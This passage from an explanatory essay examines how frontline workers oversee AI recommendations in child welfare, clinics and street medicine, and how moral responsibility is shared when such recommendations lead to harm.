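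The teams' notes suggest a possible explanation. When teams had a score, their notes more often mentioned siblings and custody and distinguished new events from old ones. The program had already summarised the history, which may have left the teams more time to consider what had changed. Almost all of the benefit was in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

The trial is weaker evidence on race, because only 170 of the children were Black. Allegheny County's summary reports that the Colorado trial found a statistically significant fall in hospitalisation disparities. Grimon and Mills have since traced a highly significant result in earlier versions of their paper to a problem with a statistical command, and no longer consider the reduction distinguishable from zero.

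### When people make the result worse

Results like Colorado's are not typical of experiments on people and AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. MIT Sloan quotes Malone as saying that many people would have expected the combination to do quite a bit better.

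That is a demanding comparison, since a team can do worse than the better partner and still beat an unaided worker. A charity that would never let software decide alone may need only an improvement on its staff's present decisions. The average also hides variation between tasks, since combinations tended to bring gains where people were better than the AI and losses where the AI was better. This fits the two-by-two table, because a person who knows less than the agent will find it hard to tell which recommendations to reject.

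Overrides can also add prejudice. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe Alex Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges saw a risk score for each defendant. Judges overrode low and moderate ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. This made the outcome more unequal than the scores alone would have, whereas human discretion in Allegheny made it less unequal. An organisation therefore can't assume that keeping a person in charge will make its decisions fairer.

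People often have information that would improve the AI's judgement, even when working together produces no gain. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) points out that researchers get reliable improvements when they collect human and AI judgements separately and combine them statistically. Much of the loss may therefore come from how people use the AI's advice.

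### Warnings in Kenyan clinics

In front-line health care, a program can check a clinician's decision after the clinician has made it. Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 24-hour clinics in Nairobi, uses AI Consult, a program in which a language model checks the clinician's record during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. The clinician may change the plan or dismiss the warning. Penda's earlier software used fixed rules for some common conditions and didn't work well across the variety of patients. The designers also had to avoid alert fatigue, where staff see so many warnings that they stop reading them.

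*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent doctors who rated visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. But there was no statistically significant difference in whether patients said they felt better afterwards.

Many people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so a real benefit could be hard to detect. The warnings may also have prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, which would look like better care to a doctor reading the record. The study is good evidence that such a program can reduce recorded mistakes in busy clinics, but it doesn't establish that patients became healthier. It is also impossible to tell from the error totals whether the warnings that clinicians dismissed were the incorrect ones.

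### What workers know that the data lack

Workers have good reason to override the agent when they know a specific fact that matters to the decision and is missing from the agent's data. They often know what has just happened. In Colorado, a child with no history could have a low score even if the caller clearly described sexual abuse, which state law requires the county to investigate. A long history could produce a high score even if the new report described nothing that counts as abuse or neglect. Workers can also see a patient's circumstances, as when a street medicine worker sees that a patient with scabies has no shower.

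An override is harder to justify when the agent already has the relevant fact and the worker disagrees only about how much it matters. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a plain-language account by Cheng's co-authors, describes an Allegheny worker who looked at criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. The worker thought that a prison term ten years ago had nothing to do with the present. This approach seems humane and may have made decisions fairer, but the worker might be discarding a useful warning, because the model already had access to criminal records and had learned from thousands of cases how far they help to predict foster care.

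Workers have a stronger argument when they object to what the model predicts. Foster care placements partly reflect the county's past decisions, so a model can predict them well and still be a poor guide to which child needs help. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, found that Allegheny's screeners relied on case details the model did not capture, and knew that its predictions did not match their own aims. A screener may be deciding whether a child is safe tonight, while the score predicts foster care placement over the next two years. Some overrides that count as errors on the tool's measure may therefore be right for the screener's purpose.

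Workers can also use missing context as an excuse to disregard the agent. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, disregarded those in the middle, and rarely changed a decision to match. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied too much on the past and lacked context. Both criticisms are fair, but they apply to nearly every case, so a worker can't use them to decide which scores to reject. A specific fact, such as "the father moved out last week", is a much better reason because a colleague can check it.

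Experience makes judgement more reliable only if workers find out when they were wrong. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, before the tool was introduced, Allegheny's screeners did not learn what happened to the families they had investigated or left alone. A screener could make the same mistake for ten years and become more confident in it. A clinician whose patients return for follow-up has a better chance of learning from mistakes.

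## What does a worker or supervisor need for oversight to be real?

Spanish police officers, Allegheny's call screeners and the doctors who review ScopeAI's reports all have some authority over what the software recommends, but their chances of stopping a bad recommendation are very different. This is because the officers can't lower a grade, the screeners can open the family's records, and the doctors may never have met the patient.

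### Four conditions for the person in charge

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions to oversee a system effectively, and that these four are enough.

Causal power means that the person can change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues contrast it with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. If an outreach worker can mark a recommendation as unsuitable but the clinician never sees the mark, the worker has only a pseudo-option. VioGén's officers have real power in one direction, because they can raise a grade, though they may be reluctant to do so when it commits an overstretched force to more checks.

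Having no power may also change how people see their job. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. This doesn't show that they actually knew less, but a worker who feels this way may look less hard for mistakes.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it. In a field team, this knowledge is usually split between people. An outreach worker may know that a patient has no shower, while the clinician knows which drugs treat scabies and when the second dose is due. Neither could correct the plan alone. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) accept in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that several people can share oversight, but say the organisation must explicitly give each of them a task. Otherwise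 the worker may assume the clinician will catch any problem, and the clinician may assume the worker would have mentioned it.

Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can remove it, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. A clinician's mind may wander by the fiftieth routine report of the day, perhaps because the first 49 were fine. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) therefore treats oversight partly as a problem of job design, and recommends making the task stimulating and giving the person some autonomy.

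Fitting intentions means the person wants to reduce the risk. Most field workers do, but their employer may also want something else from them. A clinician whose manager counts how many patients they see has a reason not to spend ten minutes on a doubtful plan. The Boston housing staff who mislaid files had plenty of power, knowledge and self-control, but used them to help the tenants they preferred.

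Sterz and colleagues say that each of the four conditions can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and they deliberately leave open how much is enough. An organisation could therefore declare that its staff meet all four without knowing whether those staff catch any mistakes. Gaube and colleagues instead define effectiveness as a reduction in how often harm happens and how bad it is. An organisation needs both approaches, because counting missed errors shows that oversight is failing and the four conditions help explain why.

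### Tracking and tracing

Oversight can also fail when every individual does their job well. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) develops an account of human control for autonomous weapons, where critics worried that a soldier might only press a button when a light came on. It sets two conditions for the system as a whole.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant facts around it and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it. HEALER responds to facts such as a refusal, but not to a shelter's reasons for putting the most isolated young people first. When workers keep overriding an agent for the same reason, the organisation should probably change the agent's objective instead of relying on workers to correct it each time.

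Applying the tracking condition also requires somebody to decide whose reasons count. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of doctors' attitudes to clinical decision-support software, makes this point. In street medicine, the company, the shelter, the clinician and the patient could easily disagree about whether to leave a second dose of medicine in a tent.

Under the tracing condition, an outcome must be traceable to at least one person who designed or used the system and who properly understands what it does and what is morally at stake. This is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because that person could be an engineer far from the patient. An official in Madrid may fully understand VioGén's secret formulas, which would help an inquiry after a death but not an officer who has to decide at midnight whether to raise a grade. A field team therefore needs someone who meets Sterz and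 colleagues' conditions when the decision is made, as well as someone who can explain the system later.

### The doctor behind ScopeAI

According to LAist, a doctor usually reviews ScopeAI's draft plan the same day, and approves the prescriptions, changes them, or arranges to see the patient if the case is complex. Fierce Healthcare reports that a licensed provider reviews and approves every recommendation. On paper, the doctor has full causal power over the plan.

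The doctor's knowledge of the patient is a weaker point. Brett Feldman, for example, chose tablets for a scabies patient because the patient had no shower, and he concluded that ScopeAI "would not work for this population". His example doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because an outreach worker could tell the doctor about the shower. But it does show that the worker needs a quick way to add facts that the program's questions don't cover, and that the doctor needs time to read them.

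Akido's best-known figure is its claim that the correct diagnosis is among ScopeAI's top three suggestions 99% of the time. Even if ScopeAI correctly ranked scabies first, the prescription could still be wrong. The figure also depends on how Akido decided which diagnosis was correct. If Akido used the diagnosis the reviewing doctor signed after seeing ScopeAI's suggestions, the figure would partly measure how often doctors agree with the program.

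The case for ScopeAI is mostly about speed and access. Karthik Murali, who runs Akido's programmes for low-income patients, told Fierce Healthcare that eight in ten of the people it cares for have a substance use disorder. The company says it can start patients on medication for opioid addiction within four hours of first contact, whereas an ordinary appointment might take days or weeks. An overdose can kill someone during that wait, so a prompt plan with some flaws could easily be better than an excellent one next month. Matt Siegler, another Akido executive, says in Healthcare Innovation's *A Growing Akido Calls Itself ‘First AI-Native Health System’ in U.S* that most providers cannot afford to have doctors walk from tent to tent every day.

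Akido also reports results, but they are hard to interpret. Fierce Healthcare reports a 40% fall in emergency department visits in some areas, and Pennic later reported a 55% fall for encampments in Los Angeles. Neither mentions a comparison group. People often accept care when their health is at its worst, so their emergency visits would tend to fall afterwards even if the program did nothing. Pennic also reports that Akido tested ScopeAI on 203,000 real patient encounters, but gives no score.

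There seems to be no published independent evaluation. Akido has set up what it describes as an independent advisory council of clinicians, insurers' representatives, patient advocates and others. The Future Communities Institute is developing measures of how well the program works, but it also leads the partnership bringing ScopeAI to the Bay Area, so it has an interest in the results.

The expansion Pennic reported in July 2026 covers a million patients. The street programme is a small part of it, with about 6,000 homeless people in Los Angeles.

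### What happens when each doctor has more patients

Before ScopeAI, each of Akido's street doctors in Los Angeles and Kern counties could look after about 200 homeless patients. Murali told LAist that the figure is now closer to 350. If doctors work the same hours, the time available for each patient falls by

1 − 200/350 = 43%

For a doctor who spends 40 hours a week on these patients, that is a drop from 12 minutes each to just under seven.

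Murali says the time saving comes from asking fewer routine questions and filling out less paperwork. If those tasks used to take at least 5.1 of the 12 minutes, and the program now does all of them, the doctor has at least as much time to think about each patient as before. If they took only three minutes, thinking time falls from nine minutes to about seven. The doctor also now has to read the program's report, which takes some of the remaining time.

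Saving time on paperwork is also different from saving time on routine questions. Few patients will miss the paperwork, but a doctor who asks where someone slept last night may learn that they have no shower, and may notice that they are confused or frightened.

A doctor in a hurry will probably catch fewer mistakes. The next table uses invented figures to show how much this could matter. In this example, the doctor reviews one draft plan per patient, and one draft in ten contains an error that would harm the patient.

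| Plans reviewed | Errors the doctor catches | Errors that reach patients | Share of patients harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 90% | 2 | 1% |
| 350 | 90% | 3.5 | 1% |
| 350 | 80% | 7 | 2% |
| 350 | 60% | 14 | 4% |

If the share of errors a doctor catches falls from 90% to 80%, each patient's risk of a missed error doubles, because the doctor now misses two errors in ten instead of one.

The larger caseload could still be worth it. In the third row, five more people come to harm than in the first, but 150 more have a doctor. If care prevents similar harm to more than five of those 150, there is less harm overall. The original 200 patients gain nothing, though, and four of them come to harm instead of two. Many people would accept that trade, but a company can't make it responsibly without knowing these numbers for its own patients.

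Akido could test fairly cheaply whether its doctors catch more errors when they have more time. It could give them old case files with known errors in the draft plans, allow 12 minutes for some and seven for others, and count the errors they catch. The test would put no patient at risk, and the doctors might learn from it. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which practice with a system's errors helped people spot them later.

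### Ways to organise the checking

Akido's doctors approve every recommendation. This gives each patient a chance of having a mistake corrected, but the work grows with every new patient, and a person who approves everything may not be checking much. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes London police officers who had to judge whether live facial recognition matches were correct. They judged three times as many matches correct as really were.

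Reviewing only exceptions gives people more time for difficult cases. Sterz and colleagues describe a version in which the program produces a set of possible answers, with a guaranteed minimum probability that the set includes the right one. If the set has one answer, the program goes ahead, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. Restricting people to these sets made decisions more accurate on some tasks.

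The danger is that nobody will review the mistakes the program makes with high confidence. Suppose the program sends a doctor 70 of the 350 plans, and these contain 25 of the 35 errors. With five times as long for each plan, the doctor catches 95% of those 25, but the other ten are never reviewed, so about 11 errors reach patients. If the doctor checked every plan, 14 errors would reach patients at a 60% catch rate and 7 at an 80% catch rate. Feldman's patient might well be among the unreviewed cases, since nothing about the diagnosis was in doubt. A doctor could reduce this risk by also checking a random sample of the plans that the program didn't send.

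Spain's police use a third design, in which officers can override the system only to increase protection. This prevents a tired or prejudiced officer from taking protection away from a woman in danger. But nobody can correct a false alarm, and checks on a woman who doesn't need them leave fewer for someone who does. There doesn't seem to be a study comparing this rule with one that allows changes in both directions. The rule also makes sense only when extra protection does little harm to anyone. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often override recommendations to release defendants, which raises the number in jail before trial. The judges may see that as protecting the public, but the defendants lose their freedom. Similarly, a child-protection visit may protect a child but frighten a family that has done nothing wrong.

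Another option is to require people to record their own judgement before they see the agent's. This has the best experimental support of these designs. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which this design reduced overreliance on the AI, although people trusted and liked it less than designs that showed the answer straight away. Clinicians in Nairobi already work in roughly this order with a program that checks notes they have written themselves (Kim, 2026, *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians*).

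ScopeAI can't copy this completely, since the program chooses many of the questions and so shapes what the doctor knows. But it could show the doctor the patient's answers first and withhold its diagnosis until the doctor has written one. If this took two minutes per patient, it would add nearly 12 hours for 350 patients. Doing it for a random tenth of them would take 70 minutes and would still show how often doctors disagree with the program before seeing its diagnosis.

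Sterz and colleagues suggest that workers who must file a report after overriding a recommendation, and doubt that they could justify the override, may leave the recommendation alone. One solution is to let workers decline a recommendation without giving reasons. So far only an argument supports this, and the drawbacks are serious, because the organisation loses information it needs to improve the agent and a prejudiced worker never has to account for a decision. Allegheny County instead required a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. A fairer compromise would let the worker act first, then ask for a short reason in a random sample of cases. The sample would include some cases where the worker followed the agent, so that agreeing takes as much explaining as disagreeing.

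Finally, an organisation can audit overrides afterwards. Audits can reveal patterns that no single reviewer would see, such as harsher treatment of one racial group. But they come too late for the person already harmed, and they need many cases. If a doctor changed 5% of 350 plans, an audit would have only 17 or 18 changes to study. Auditors also need to check the recommendations that staff accepted, because those include every error that staff missed.

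For a program like ScopeAI, the most promising combination is probably to have the doctor approve every prescription, limit the doctor's caseload based on tested error rates, and have the doctor make the first judgement in a random sample of cases. The worker who met the patient should also be able to put a plan on hold until the doctor calls back. These checks would use some of the time the program saves.

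### Can oversight make a bad tool look safe?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks promises of human oversight often do more harm than good. He examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. None required anyone to test, before an agency adopted an algorithm, whether people could oversee it.

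According to Green, most research suggests that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, partly because of automation bias, and that they often override it when it is right. Green concludes that policies relying on human oversight give false reassurance, and that agencies therefore adopt tools they would otherwise have to fix or abandon. In Detroit, police arrested an innocent Black man after a false facial recognition match. Because a detective was involved, the tool was easier to defend. The police chief blamed the investigation and said the technology hadn't failed, though he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

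In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentences only if it changes some of them, so there is no reason to use one that never does.

Green adds that even perfect oversight would not justify a tool with an unjust purpose, and could make the tool harder to oppose. *Humanwashing* (2026) extends the criticism to AI products more widely, and says that regulation has given developers an incentive to claim a "human in the loop" without explaining what that person does.

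Defenders of oversight can reply that the evidence is more mixed than this. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators found a system's errors. Green acknowledges that Allegheny's screeners overrode many faulty scores, and the later Colorado trial linked a score that staff were free to ignore with fewer injuries to children. In all these examples, the workers had independent information about the family and real authority to disagree. The examples suggest that oversight can work when staff have what they need, which is a reason to provide it rather than give up on oversight.

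Green doesn't want to remove people either. Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all, then show by experiment that staff can oversee it, and then get public approval. The disagreement is mostly about the burden of proof. Green would assume that oversight doesn't work until somebody shows that it does, which seems the safer assumption on the evidence so far. That assumption applies to ScopeAI too, even though Akido is a private company, because public insurance pays for its street medicine. A licensed provider reviews every ScopeAI recommendation, but that doesn't establish how many bad recommendations the provider stops.

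The best objection to Green's standard is that waiting for proof can also hurt people. Green mostly discusses courts and agencies that would otherwise make the decision themselves, whereas a homeless patient may otherwise have no doctor. Delaying a useful program for years would leave those patients without care. But a test with old case files needs only some of the doctors' time, so Akido could run one before raising caseloads further.

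## Who is morally responsible when a recommendation leads to harm?

When oversight fails, as when a doctor approves a bad plan or an officer leaves a low grade in place, people want to know whose fault it was. The answer depends so much on the details that this section follows one invented case closely.

A drop-in centre for homeless young people uses an agent that works like HEALER. The agent proposes four people for a training group, including a 19-year-old woman, and a worker invites her. She accepts without knowing who else will be there. One of the other three is a former boyfriend who used to hit her. After the session he follows her to where she is staying and attacks her.

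The agent had no data about abuse. A few weeks earlier, another client had told the worker that the man had been violent to a girlfriend, without naming her. The centre used to allow 15 minutes per invitation, enough for a worker to read the case notes and speak to the person privately. Its director had cut this to three minutes, saving 48 minutes on each group of four, so that staff could run more groups.

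The man is to blame for the attack, no matter how many other people made mistakes. It is much less obvious who is responsible for putting the woman in a room with him.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that people are to blame for what happened only if they had control over it and knew enough about what they were doing. Kiener (2025) calls these the control condition and the epistemic condition. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) uses a related definition from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, under which people are to blame for a harm if they caused it through some fault of their own. Ignorance is an excuse only when it isn't itself a fault. For example, a driver who never looks in the mirror can't escape blame by saying they didn't see the cyclist.

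The agent produced the woman's name, but it did not understand that she could be in danger, so it cannot be blamed.

The worker controlled the invitation and could have held it back, spoken to a supervisor, or asked the woman in private whether there was anyone she would rather not be in a group with. Asking her would have taken about a minute and could have been done without accusing anyone. Whether the worker knew enough to act is less clear. A second-hand story that doesn't name the victim is a poor reason to exclude a man from a service he may need, but it is a good enough reason to ask the question. The worker is somewhat at fault, and would be far more at fault if the client had named the woman.

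The director controlled every invitation, not just this one. The director had never heard of this man, but anyone who runs such a centre should expect some clients to be afraid of others. The 15-minute checks gave workers a chance to find out. The director decided that staff would find out less, so the resulting ignorance isn't much of an excuse. A shortage of money might be a better excuse. If the alternative was closing the centre two days a week, cutting the checks was at least a serious attempt to help people, though the director could still have told staff to keep the one-minute question.

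The developer seems to have the best excuse, because nobody had given the program any information about abuse, but a developer could foresee this kind of meeting from the design alone. HEALER's method of picking one person from each cluster of friends could make it more likely. Two close friends in the same cluster can't both get a place, but a woman who has cut off contact with a former boyfriend and his friends will tend to end up in a different cluster from him, so the two of them can. The developer of the invented agent didn't work this out or give staff a way to mark two people who must not meet.

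The woman agreed to attend, but nobody told her who was coming, so her agreement takes no responsibility away from the others.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

On this account, several people share the fault. Much of the philosophical writing on machines and blame concerns the opposite worry, that nobody is to blame.

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that people can be blamed only for what they control. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from its manual what it will do, and so has control over it. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected it. Machines that learn can change their own rules while in use, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what they will do in a particular situation. Matthias argues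 that nobody then has enough control to be blamed, and concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap, where nobody is responsible for the harm they cause.

One of his examples is a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted that particular wait.

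People can be to blame for a risk, though, even if they can't predict who will suffer from it, as when someone leaves broken glass on a beach. In the invented case, nobody could have predicted these four names, but the director and the developer could both have predicted that an unchecked list would eventually bring together two people who should be kept apart. Matthias allows for something like this in a footnote, accepting that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning of their dangers.

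Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, argues that there is a similar gap in responsibility by ruling out the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine in turn. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering. The programmers are not to blame if they warned the buyer that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets, or if it has enough autonomy to make choices they could neither predict nor control. A commanding officer who fires artillery accepts the risk of a stray shell and would be to blame for it, but blaming the officer becomes unfair once the aircraft really chooses its own targets. The machine can't be blamed either, because holding someone responsible makes sense only if we could punish them, and only something that can suffer can be punished.

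Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong because respect for the dead requires that somebody can answer for their deaths, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why it happened. The woman in the invented case has the same kind of claim to an explanation, and telling her that the program picked her would not satisfy it.

### What changes when a person can refuse

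Both arguments are about machines that act without human approval. A field team's agent only recommends actions, so a person always decides whether to take them.

Matthias considers having an expert check a program that looks for lung cancer cells, and rejects the idea. The program's developers meant it for places with no specialist, and he says that if every machine had an expert to check it, nobody would need the machine. He dismisses the idea too quickly, because a doctor who checks a program's drafts may be able to treat more people than one who writes everything from scratch. This is why Akido uses ScopeAI.

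Sparrow accepts that human approval avoids his problem in the short to medium term, but adds that a version of it remains if the person depends heavily on what a machine reports. His example is a fighter pilot whose display marks other aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire, but may be unable to check the label. Someone with the power to refuse a recommendation therefore controls the action, but may not know enough to use that power well.

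It therefore makes sense to ask what each person could have checked. The worker at the drop-in centre couldn't check whether these four people would spread the message best, so the worker would bear little of the blame if the list's only fault had been that it reached few people. But the worker could have found out whether the woman was afraid of someone, and was better placed to do so than the director or the developer.

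The worker's power to refuse a recommendation doesn't reduce anyone else's responsibility, just as two people who each forget to lock a gate can't use the other's mistake as an excuse.

### Replies to the gap

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman distinguishes those who deny that the responsibility gap exists, those who accept it without much concern, and those who consider it a serious problem, whether or not they think it can be solved.

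Daniel Tigard takes the first view in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. He treats responsibility as a flexible practice with several parts, including answering for what one did and deserving blame for it. Kiener also rejects the gap, and argues that harm from AI usually leaves too many responsible people rather than too few. This view fits the invented case well, because the director, the developer and the worker each had some control and each knew, or should have known, something important.

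The same harm could have happened with nobody at fault except the man. Suppose that the worker had heard no rumour, had 15 minutes, read the notes and asked the woman whom she wanted to avoid. She named the man, but he had registered under a false name and nobody recognised him. The developer had given staff a way to keep people apart, and they had used it. Matthias's example of a faultless loss is a Mars vehicle that falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and slow radio signals, where society bears the loss. Such bad luck existed long before learning machines, and it doesn't mean that the woman should bear the harm alone. The centre would still owe her an explanation, a safe place to stay and a change in how it registers people.

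In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher argues instead that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs or fails somebody, and leaving such a choice to a machine can relieve people of a terrible burden. This argument may have some force when a centre has two places and twenty people who need them equally, but it doesn't apply to the invented case, where a one-minute question could have avoided the harm without failing anyone else.

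Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person could agree in advance to answer for whatever a machine does, in exchange for the social prestige of a high office. That could suit a charity director or company head, who gets status and usually a larger salary for taking the job, but it would be unfair to an outreach worker, who gets neither. Organisations may still impose much the same responsibility on workers by requiring them to sign off every output, without offering anything in return.

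Others place responsibility on the people who chose the system or profited from it. Cooper and colleagues note that accountable people may include some who did not directly cause the harm, because they have money, can explain what happened, or hold a senior position. In the invented case, choosing the system is a better guide to responsibility than profiting from it. The director chose both the agent and the cut, but the people who gained most from the cut were probably the young people who got places in the extra groups, and they owe the woman nothing. Profit would matter more if a company trying to sell more licences had persuaded the centre to reduce its checks.

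### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) argued that so many officials contribute to a government decision, in such different ways, that it is difficult to hold any one of them responsible. He called this the problem of many hands. Two common responses are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame the organisation as a whole, but Thompson thought that both distort what responsibility means.

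In the invented case, for example, blaming only the director ignores that only the worker had heard the rumour. If the centre announces that "we all let her down", the woman has nobody in particular to question, and the director doesn't have to explain the cut.

Thompson preferred to ask what each individual caused and whether they acted willingly, then to examine their excuses. The worker might say that a colleague would have sent the same invitation. Even if that is true, the worker sent it, and the colleague hadn't heard the rumour. The worker might also say that three minutes was too short. That is a good excuse for not reading the case notes but a weak one for not asking a one-minute question. The director could say that the worker should have reported the rumour. That is a fair criticism, but it doesn't explain why the director removed the time for following it up. The developer could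 say that staff should check every list, but that excuse is weaker because the developer didn't tell them what to check for.

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command already provides a way to distribute responsibility for autonomous weapons. A charity could copy part of this by writing down who approves the agent, who sets the time for checks and who receives warnings. But the developer is usually outside the charity's hierarchy, so no manager at the centre can order it to explain its clusters.

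In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computers and described three further barriers to accountability. Developers may treat errors as unavoidable "bugs", people may blame the computer, and companies may own software while refusing liability for it. At the drop-in centre, the developer could call the missing information a known limitation, the director could say that the system made the selection, and the licence could put every risk on the customer. Nissenbaum worried that nobody would step forward, either out of honest confusion or to avoid blame. Kiener's surplus of responsible people doesn't remove this worry, since each person can reasonably point to several others.

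Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, adds that the problem makes failures harder to investigate and correct. If the centre can't establish why the two were in the same group, it may bring together another pair next month.

It therefore helps to separate blame from the duty to answer for harm. Cooper and colleagues draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relationship in which someone must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgement and possibly impose sanctions. An organisation has to decide who must answer, for what, to whom and in what circumstances, and it can do this before anything goes wrong. The drop-in centre could make its director answerable to the woman, and to a representative if she wants one, for any harm that follows from a list. The director would then have to explain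 even if nobody had proved negligence.

### Why the worker gets the blame

When many people contribute to a harm, blame often falls on whoever was closest to it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

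Elish's examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who were used to monitoring it. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The stall warning stopped at the steepest angles, so it started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and was replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes.

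She explains that automation controls the plane for most of the flight, but regulations still make the pilot the final authority. Regulators also certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. When a handover goes badly, the software has therefore met the certification requirements, so only the pilot can have failed.

Elish doesn't deny that the pilots made mistakes. The worker at the drop-in centre made one too. If the centre reports only that "a member of staff failed to act on information about a client", that will be true, but it will leave out the director's cut and the developer's clusters.

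Operators do not always become a crumple zone that absorbs the blame for an accident. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had given no dose. The public blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish suggests that this was partly because the operators could not have known about the fault, and partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. On this reasoning, the worker who heard a rumour is far more exposed to blame than one who heard nothing, particularly if the attack is in the news the next day. Staff who see a colleague punished for admitting to having heard a rumour may stop passing on what clients tell them, which would make the next group more dangerous.

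Departing from the recommendation would not have made the worker safe from blame either.

| | The man is a danger to her | The man is no danger to her |
|---|---|---|
| Worker invites her | He attacks her, and people ask why the worker ignored the rumour | Nobody gives it any thought |
| Worker leaves her out | Nobody learns what the worker prevented | She loses a place because of gossip, and the worker has to justify it |

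When an override prevents harm, there is no incident to notice, so a manager who looks only at known results will see the worker's bad decisions and miss the good ones. Luck also distorts the judgement. If the man had missed the session, as many invited young people did in HEALER's pilots, the worker would have made the same mistake and nobody would have noticed. Philosophers call this moral luck, and they disagree about whether it should affect how much blame a person deserves. It clearly shouldn't affect what the centre learns, since the invitation was equally careless either way.

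A fairer test is what a competent colleague would have done with the same information and the same three minutes. This worker fell short if most would have asked the woman a question, but if most would have sent the invitation, disciplining one person will do very little to help the next client. "I followed the recommendation" is a reasonable defence when the agent had better information than the worker, but a poor one when the worker had information that the agent lacked.

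### Who answers for an AI-written record?

British social workers already face a version of this problem with programs that record conversations and write case notes. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, published a study of these tools in February 2026, based on 39 interviews across 17 local authorities. Oliver Bruff, who co-wrote the study, explains in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* that some interviewees were senior managers or technical experts, although news reports describe all 39 as social workers.

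The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the study's finding that social workers "assume full responsibility" for the tools. Bruff says they accept the duty to check and correct the notes as part of their professional ethics. But they have no shared idea of what checking means. Some go through the notes line by line and save no time, while others spend two minutes looking for obvious errors and then paste the text into the council's system.

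Some of the errors were serious. One program wrote that a client had shown signs of suicidal thinking when the client had never mentioned it. The social worker caught that mistake, but others were missed. An interviewee quoted in Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* had seen a child's file that contained wrong names or irrelevant talk about somebody's cat. According to Bruff, nobody reported such errors in their own finished work, though people had seen possible ones in their colleagues' work. At least some of these people are probably too confident in their own checking. The study doesn't show how often errors occur, because there were few interviews and councils mostly measure the time saved.

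If a false record leads to a wrong decision about someone's care, Bruff leaves open whether the social worker, several parties within the system, or the company that built the underlying model should answer for it. Community Care's *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias* reports, however, that the British Association of Social Workers holds the social worker who uses the tool ultimately accountable, while urging employers to provide training and clear rules. Eichler (2026) reports in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* that the Ada researchers warn workers may carry a disproportionate share of the risk. CASCAIDr (2026), a social care organisation, summarises the problem as accountability drifting downwards without matching support.

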